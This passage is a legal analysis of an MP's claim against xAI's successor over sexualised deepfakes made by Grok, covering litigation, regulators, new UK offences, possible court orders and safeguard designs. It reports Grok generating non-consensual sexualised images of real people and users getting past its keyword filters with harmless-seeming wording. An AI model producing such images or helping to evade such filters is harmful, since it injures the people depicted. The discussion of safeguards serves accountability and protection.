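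The judge refused to pause or transfer the suit on 28 September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Kim (2026) reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* that he had already let the plaintiffs stay anonymous because he thought their fears of retaliation were reasonable. These rulings went against xAI but did not decide whether it is responsible for the images.

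Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, has had less success in New York. She alleges that Grok made and posted nude pictures of her, some based on photographs from her childhood. In January, a federal judge refused her an immediate order against the company but told it to explain why she should not get one later, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026).

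In July, a New York judge refused to delay the transfer to Texas of what appears to be the same case. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that the plaintiff had not shown that her challenge to the transfer was likely to succeed. Both rulings favoured the company, but they would give an English judge little guidance on who is responsible for an image.

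Any American ruling on that question may depend on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It does not protect a company responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A social network can therefore usually rely on section 230 when a user uploads a picture. To rely on it too, xAI would have to argue that a picture made by its own model also came from the user.

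Even if xAI won that argument, the ruling would not help SpaceXSI much in London, because Section 230 is an immunity that Congress gave online services and Britain has nothing as broad. A ruling against xAI would be slightly more useful to Asato, since a judge would have found that the company helped create the picture, though that is not the same as finding that it was a controller.

Another American case may test how far responsibility extends beyond the company that runs the service. Lieff Cabraser has added Stability AI to its lawsuit against xAI over child abuse images. The firm alleges that other companies built nudification apps on models that Stability had released for anyone to download. Stability did not run those apps, so it can argue more plausibly than xAI that it only made a tool.

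### Minnesota's ban on AI nudification

xAI's biggest reported success came in a dispute over a Minnesota law that bans AI products from generating nudified images of people. The state's lawmakers passed it by 197 votes to 1. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the right to free speech under the First Amendment.

A federal judge, Donovan Frank, refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification law on 31 July and again on 4 September. He found it hard to believe that xAI faced urgent harm, because it had waited almost three months to sue. He also noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, according to the ruling quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Frank did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment,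 according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

xAI's lawyers gave notice that they would take the case to a federal appeals court, MPR News (2026) reported. That court sided with the company and put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

The pause shows that a ban on what an AI tool can generate may face serious free speech objections in America. It has little bearing on whether users alone are responsible for the images. English judges also weigh free expression against privacy in a way that American law often does not allow.

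### What regulators are investigating

Regulators have mostly focused on what the companies did to prevent abuse rather than on who typed the prompts. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, including the spread of manipulated sexual images. The Commission said those risks "appear to have materialised", according to the Amsterdam judgment.

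In Britain, Ofcom opened its own investigation into X. It could not investigate xAI, as the law firm JMW noted in *Non-consensual intimate images*, so the investigation may reveal more about how X handled reports like Asato's than about how xAI designed Grok.

The ICO's investigation is closer to Asato's claim because it concerns data protection and covers both X's Irish company and X.AI LLC. An ICO decision that the chatbot company was a controller for the January images would support her case, though the High Court would still have to decide for itself. A finding that users were the only controllers would help SpaceXSI equally.

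California's attorney general has also been investigating, KQED reports. The Reuters report in Claims Journal on 20 November said regulators in several countries were still investigating Grok. An open investigation is not evidence that a company broke the law, so Asato cannot rely on the number of regulators involved.

### The new offence of supplying a nudification tool

Parliament has made both users and suppliers criminally responsible. A user can commit an offence by creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. Since 29 June 2026, a company can also commit an offence by making or supplying the tool.

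Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates the new offence by adding section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It covers anyone who builds, modifies, provides or offers a "thing", which can be a program or an online service, for generating purported intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant was making or supplying it for that use.

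The supplier has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent. Like Article 25 of the UK GDPR, this makes the company answerable for its safeguards even when someone else chooses the victim. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Directors and managers can be guilty too if the company commits the offence with their consent or connivance.

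It is uncertain whether Grok falls within the offence. In their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), ministers described the measure as a ban on "nudification tools", which clearly fits an app whose only function is to undress people. SpaceXSI could argue that a reasonable person would think it supplies Grok for answering questions and making all kinds of pictures. A prosecutor could point to spicy mode and to how easily people got sexualised images from Grok in January, but would need evidence of how it worked after 29 June.

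The Act also protects internet companies that only provide access to a network, transmit information or host what users give them. SpaceXSI could not easily rely on these exemptions for Grok, because Grok is its own product rather than other people's material. X might be able to use the hosting exemption if a user posted a nudification program there, but only if X did not know about the program and removed it promptly after finding out.

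Because SpaceXSI is American, there may also be a dispute about whether the offence covers its actions. The Act extends the offence to some conduct abroad by UK nationals and UK-incorporated companies. For a company incorporated elsewhere, prosecutors would probably have to show that it supplied or offered the tool in England and Wales. Making Grok available to users there might be enough.

The offence cannot apply to what xAI did in January, and it does not give Asato a right to compensation. SpaceXSI could also argue that Parliament would not have needed a new offence if existing law already made AI companies responsible for such images. Asato would answer that criminal and civil law have different purposes. Parliament may have wanted to punish suppliers while leaving victims free to sue them, and section 99 does not remove a company's duties under data protection law.

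The same Act also requires platforms to have systems that take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) adds that AI chatbots such as Grok must protect users from illegal content, which should narrow the gap that kept xAI outside Ofcom's investigation. These duties came too late for Asato's reports in January. Even if they had applied, X could have argued that some of the pictures were not intimate.

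## Could a court order Grok never to depict her?

A judge could order SpaceXSI to stop Grok making sexualised images of Asato, but is unlikely to ban all depictions of her. A compliance order can only enforce data protection law, which does not forbid every picture of an MP. No known safeguard works every time, so the company could also breach an absolute ban while trying to obey it. Asato is more likely to get an order that requires the company to adopt and test specific safeguards.

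### What section 167 allows

Under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a court that is "satisfied that there has been an infringement" of the applicant's data protection rights can order a controller to take, or refrain from taking, "steps specified in the order". It can also set a deadline for each step.

Even if she wins on data protection, the judge can refuse to make an order, because the Act says only that a court "may" make one. Any order must also be for the purpose of securing compliance with data protection law. If the judge found the bikini picture unlawful but the hammer and sickle picture lawful, a ban on Grok making more pictures like the second one would be hard to justify.

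SpaceXSI's argument that users were the controllers may not fully protect it from an order. Section 167 also lets a court make an order against "a processor acting on behalf of that controller". If the judge decided that the users controlled the processing and infringed Asato's rights, the company might still have to take steps as their processor. No reported case seems to have tested this, and such an order would be odd when the users are not part of the lawsuit.

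People have mostly used section 167 for simpler disputes. According to the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, someone can use it when an organisation refuses to hand over their personal data. In the High Court case *Michael Ashley v The Commissioners for HMRC*, the claimant said he would rely on it in a dispute with the tax authority, partly over redactions in data it had disclosed. In *s.167 Data Protection Act 2018*, a claimant writing as article79 reported getting an order against the Highland Council from a Scottish court in May 2025, in a claim brought solely to get that order. None of these cases involved redesigning a product.

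Her request for deletion is more conventional. If the company unlawfully made a picture of her, it would struggle to find a lawful reason to keep it. The judge would probably let it keep copies as evidence until the case ends. But SpaceXSI cannot delete "every copy", because some may be on strangers' phones, and posts on X are on a platform run by a company that Asato is not suing.

### How an injunction differs

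Asato could also ask for an injunction, which relies on the court's general power to stop a legal wrong. It would follow from her privacy claim, so it could be available even if she lost on data protection. A judge can grant an injunction before the harm happens, as Eady did when he banned Mark Quigley from publishing his novella, and can grant a temporary one before trial. Section 167 requires an infringement first, which in a disputed case normally means waiting for the trial.

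An injunction and a compliance order are both court orders, and a company that disobeys either can be in contempt of court. They differ mainly in what they can cover. An injunction based on privacy would cover only pictures that intrude on Asato's private life. A compliance order could deal with how SpaceXSI designs Grok, because Article 25 of the UK GDPR sets duties on design.

SpaceXSI could avoid both by giving the court an undertaking, a formal promise that carries the same penalties if broken. Asato's side has left this option open. Her solicitor said in July that she wanted an order to bring the systems into compliance "if xAI refuses to do so", The Next Web reported.

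### How precise the order must be

An order has to make clear what the defendant must do, because the penalties for contempt can be severe and the person alleging it has to prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt.

The phrase "effective and permanent technical measures" would probably fail this test on its own, because it does not say what the measures are or how often they could fail and still count as effective. Press accounts also differ on the scope of the request. JURIST says Asato wants to stop Grok generating "images of her", Claims Journal refers to manipulated images, and GDN Online to non-consensual sexualised ones. The first version would prevent her own office from using Grok to make a campaign poster showing her face, while the third would still allow most political satire.

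Her lawyers could make the order more precise by specifying either a result or a method. Requiring a result, such as no sexualised images of Asato, would be clear, but every failure would be a breach. If the order instead required a method, such as a particular filter, the company could comply by installing it, but the filter could become useless when the company released a new model.

English judges are also wary of orders that would keep bringing the parties back to court. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to order a supermarket chain to keep a loss-making shop open, partly because judges might have had to rule repeatedly on whether it was running the shop properly. The court was more comfortable with orders to achieve a result, since a judge can inspect the finished work. Asato is asking for a result, but SpaceXSI would have to keep achieving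 it for as long as Grok exists.

### Blocking her name

The simplest safeguard is software that checks each request for "Jess Asato" and variants of her name, and refuses to make a picture if it finds one. This costs almost nothing to run and needs no data about her face.

A filter on Asato's name would have done little in January, because people could reply to a photograph of her and ask Grok to change "her" without typing a name. It would help more when someone asks for a new picture of her by name without supplying a photograph. It would also block innocent requests, such as an illustration for an article about her work in Parliament, unless the company combined it with a check for sexual content.

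Word filters also fail when people use indirect wording. xAI told Canada's privacy regulator that users had got past its safeguards with terms that seemed harmless. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of those safeguards, which included checks on requests and finished images. Some of these checks looked for key words.

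### Matching her face

Face matching can identify Asato when a request doesn't name her. Software turns a photograph of her face into a set of numbers, called a template. It does the same for each face in the photographs that users want to edit, and refuses the edit if a template is close enough to hers.

SpaceXSI would have to decide how closely a picture must resemble Asato before the software blocks it. With a strict standard, the software will miss some pictures of her, particularly those taken from the side or in poor light, but loosening the standard will block more pictures of strangers who look like her.

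A system that blocks images of one MP might affect few other users, but it may be a poor way to protect everyone, because wrongful blocks increase with each person added. Grok made about 4.6 million images in the 11 days that the Center for Countering Digital Hate studied, or roughly 420,000 a day. If the software wrongly matched one image in 100,000 to Asato, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would block about four innocent images a day. If 10,000 people had the same protection, with the same error rate for each, it would wrongly block around 40,000 a day, nearly a tenth of the total.

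### The problem of holding her biometric data

To stop Grok from using Asato's face, SpaceXSI would have to keep a mathematical description of it, called a face template. A face template is biometric data when a company uses it to identify someone, and Article 9 of the UK GDPR treats it as sensitive.

Asato could solve her part of the problem by giving explicit consent. The order would then need to let the company use the template only for blocking, and require it to store the template securely and delete it if she withdrew her consent. This would be compatible with her request that the company not train Grok on her data, as long as the order kept blocking separate from training.

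Other people's faces are harder to deal with. To find Asato, the software must scan everyone in an uploaded photograph, and the others have not agreed to it. In a 2019 case about police facial recognition cameras in South Wales, the High Court held that the software processed the biometric data of passers-by, even when they matched nobody on the police list and their data was deleted almost immediately. SpaceXSI might be able to rely on an exception for preventing unlawful acts, but it would have to show that the scanning was necessary. That would be difficult if it could protect Asato without identifying anyone.

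### Checking the finished picture

Output checks examine what Grok has made before anyone sees it. They work regardless of how the user phrased the request, and can catch sexual details that nobody asked for, which matters for the chloroform video. The company could use them to block all sexualised pictures of real people, or add face matching to block only sexualised pictures of Asato.

Filters catch only what their designers built them to detect. Video is especially hard to filter because a scene can become sexual partway through, and its meaning may depend on what changes from one frame to the next.

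The published figures on how well xAI's combined safeguards work are not encouraging. X told the Canadian commissioner in March that the January changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it was unclear from what total, and xAI gave no figures for Grok's separate app and website. The commissioner concluded in June that the companies had not shown that their newer safeguards were effective.

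xAI told the commissioner that on 8 January it stopped the @Grok account from responding to prompts that would produce sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. Users began asking for images of Asato around three days later. If both dates are right, either the measure failed or the company did not count some of those images as sexualised. This strengthens her argument for an order that includes tests, because an undefined promise to block "sexualised" images might not cover the pictures she complains about.

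### Refusing to edit pictures of real people

Grok could refuse every request to edit a photograph of a real person. The software would need to detect a face but not identify it, so the company would hold no template of Asato's face. This would be the most reliable way to prevent a repeat of January's images.

It would also restrict lawful use the most. People could no longer remove a stranger from a holiday photograph or try out a haircut on a picture of themselves. An exception for people who consent would help, but the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a large social network or a freely available chatbot.

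Under a narrower rule, Grok would refuse only edits that sexualise a real person or make their clothes more revealing. xAI told the commissioner it had improved its ability to reject requests to remove or alter clothing. Rival chatbots' refusals in the Reuters tests suggest that this approach can work well against plain requests, though perhaps less well against users who keep rewording their requests.

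The commissioner thought the companies could have built a safer image tool with comparable costs and benefits. That supports Asato, although the published findings include no cost calculation. A general rule against sexualised edits looks like the best way to protect her, because it would allow ordinary editing and would not require scanning millions of faces to find hers. It would not stop the kitchen picture or the political ones, but her claim is weakest for those images.

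### Training the model to forget her

The last option is to change the model itself. A company can train it further so that her name no longer produces her face, for example by rewarding it for drawing a generic woman instead. Researchers call this unlearning, but it can suppress her likeness without removing all trace of it. What a model has learned about a person is spread across a vast number of numerical settings, along with what it has learned about other people, so the training may also make the model worse at drawing people who resemble her.

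Unlearning would do little to prevent the kind of abuse Asato suffered, because users supplied her photograph. The Canadian commissioner reports that in July 2025 xAI replaced its Aurora image model with Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in a source photograph.

The method is more relevant to her separate request that the company not train on her data. SpaceXSI could remove pictures of her before training its next model, which would be more reliable than trying to remove her from an existing one. But it would first have to find them, probably by face matching again, because many have no caption or one that doesn't name her.

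### Can any of this be permanent?

A judge could make an order with no end date and let either side ask to change it later. No filter could satisfy such an order indefinitely, because users find new ways round filters and companies replace their models. xAI, for example, changed image models about seven months after launching Aurora.

The order could therefore require SpaceXSI to test its safeguards before each major release, fix failures by a deadline after Asato reports them, and give her the results. The company has already agreed to something similar in Canada, where it and X told the commissioner they would provide annual independent third-party audits, with statistics on how well the safeguards work, until they had fully resolved the problem. They also promised regular monitoring. After those commitments, SpaceXSI would find it hard to argue that testing and auditing were unworkable.

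The order would also need to cover the right versions of Grok. According to the commissioner, xAI operates the @Grok account and the Grok app and website, while X Corp. provides the chatbot built into X. An order against SpaceXSI alone would clearly cover the services it operates. For the chatbot built into X, Asato's lawyers would want the order to require SpaceXSI to put the safeguards in the model or software it supplies.

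### Enforcing an order against an American company

If SpaceXSI disobeyed, Asato would have to return to the High Court and prove contempt. The court could fine the company, seize its property in England, or punish any directors responsible. Unlike the Amsterdam court, it would not normally set a daily penalty in advance. It is not publicly clear what property SpaceXSI has in England, and its managers may have little reason to fear arrest if they stay in America.

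An English order would be difficult to enforce in the United States. In its Dutch lawsuit, Offlimits gave xAI's registered address as Palo Alto, California. California's statute for recognising foreign court judgments covers only those for money. An American judge could still choose to respect an English order about Grok's design, but SpaceXSI would object that the order restricted free speech.

In a discouraging precedent from 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, but a federal court in California then blocked enforcement in the United States under section 230. SpaceXSI may have less right to that protection because Grok makes the pictures itself. The company might also rely on the SPEECH Act, a 2010 American law that bars enforcement of foreign libel judgments that conflict with the First Amendment. The act's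 definition of libel also covers similar claims over emotional distress or putting someone in a false light.

SpaceXSI still has practical reasons to obey, because it sells Grok in Britain and openly breaching a High Court order would damage its position with customers and regulators. But it could obey only for users in Britain, as it limited some of its January restrictions by country. People elsewhere could then still make images of Asato and post them where British users could see them.

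Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, whichever is greater, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to make payment providers or advertisers withdraw from the platform. Asato cannot use those powers, and they apply to X rather than SpaceXSI. But she could get a binding court order. The Canadian commissioner had no power to issue a binding order or a fine, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*. He asked the companies to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked, and they refused.

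### How much money she could receive

Asato can seek compensation for distress under both claims, but not twice for the same distress. She also wants aggravated damages, which depend partly on SpaceXSI's conduct. A judge might consider whether it charged for a feature it knew people were abusing. X's rejection of her reports would count only if SpaceXSI shared responsibility for it.

The courts have not finally settled whether a data protection claim has to reach a minimum level of seriousness. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), 432 current and former police officers sued after a pension administrator posted their benefit statements to old addresses. The Court of Appeal held that there was no such threshold and that the officers did not have to prove distress, although any fear of misuse had to be well founded. The administrator appealed to the UK Supreme Court, whose case summary, *Michael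 Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited*, gives the hearing dates as 7 and 8 October 2026. No judgment seems to have followed by early December.

The result should not matter much for the assault video, which would pass any sensible threshold, but it could matter for the kitchen picture. The barristers Curtain and Foster (2025) point out in *Court of Appeal confirms no de minimis principle applies in data protection* that privacy claims already have a threshold. If data protection law has none, Asato could recover a small sum for a picture that was too trivial to support her privacy claim.

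No earlier case is a close comparison for the amount of damages. The *Farley* officers were claiming about £1,250 each by the time of the first hearing, over letters that most of them could not show anyone had read. Max Mosley received £60,000 in 2008, and the woman in *FGX v Gaunt* received about £97,000 after a man secretly filmed her naked and put the images on a pornographic website. The images in both cases were real, and the woman in *FGX* developed a lasting psychiatric illness. Asato's award would probably be lower than either, but Computer Weekly reports that it could be the first in Britain for a sexually explicit deepfake.

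### Whether she should get so broad an order

The best argument for a broad order is that narrower measures have already failed. The Canadian commissioner found that xAI, in its own privacy assessment, had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk because of its safeguards, and Grok went on to make huge numbers of them. If the order covered only the January pictures, someone could make a new one and Asato would have to complain again. Compensation would not prevent that, and a company as large as SpaceX could treat the payments as a running cost.

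SpaceXSI can reply that a court should prohibit only unlawful images of Asato. People are entitled to caricature an MP, and a ban on depicting her would give her more control over her image than English judges have allowed other public figures. It would also expose the company to contempt proceedings whenever someone found a new way past its filters. And if she is entitled to special protection, so is everyone else Grok could depict, which would require thousands of orders or a database of faces. Parliament and regulators are better placed than one judge to design a system on that scale.

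These objections are convincing against a total ban, but much weaker against an order that Grok must refuse to sexualise photographs of Asato, with regular tests and a deadline for fixing failures. SpaceXSI's rules already forbid undressing real people, so such an order would have little effect on lawful users. The company could argue that its current safeguards make an order unnecessary, but it would need to show the judge recent test results.
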